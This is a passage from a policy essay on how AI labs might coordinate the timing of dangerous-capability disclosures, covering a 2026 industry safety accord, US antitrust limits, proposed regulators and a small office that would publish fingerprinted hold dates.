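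An industry agreement would stop a careful lab from losing out to a careless one. The nearest thing so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings would be a natural place to agree on a common release format. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*, 2026).

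Competition law limits what the labs can settle there. US antitrust law bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety motive is not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price, although their professional society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. An agreement that every lab will publish danger scores at 7 a.m., alongside the same baselines, restricts nobody's sales and should be fairly safe. An agreement that nobody launches a model until 30 days after testing is much riskier because it delays products for customers. An agreement to share unpublished launch dates is probably the riskiest, since it would help the labs avoid competing.

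The President's signature doesn't change that, because only Congress can exempt companies from antitrust law. It has done so in the Defense Production Act, for example, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement that the government has formally approved and supervises. Labs can also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would sue over a plan.

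A neutral body could set release timing for all the labs without their having to agree among themselves. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator, much like the one Hassabis had proposed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts that model with Amodei's preference for a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block releases from the first day. The administration's draft order for a self-regulatory body has since stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, Trump spoke of a 10-person safety board but didn't say who would sit on it (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)).

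These proposals are for bodies that test models, but a tester with early access to every lab would have serious problems. Nguyen and colleagues expect it to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They also worry about industry funding, which they compare to the fees credit-rating agencies took from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. Such a body would hold market-moving secrets about several listed companies at once, so one dishonest employee could do a lot of damage. An agency that a president can reshape is also vulnerable to the request about the vote.

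An office that only tracked release dates could avoid most of this. When a lab confirmed a finding, it would send the office a cryptographic fingerprint of its report, the kind of result, the reason for the hold and the date the hold ends. The office would never see the report. On the end date it would automatically publish the entry, and if the lab had not released the matching report by then, everyone would know that an unreleased report existed. The office would need a handful of staff, who would be banned from trading, and a good web developer.

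The office's entries would still be sensitive. Someone could trade on an entry that read only "Dangerous capability, hold ends 14 March", so the office would have to keep each entry secret until its hold ended. The office also couldn't tell from a fingerprint whether the report was accurate or complete, so checking that would remain the evaluators' job.
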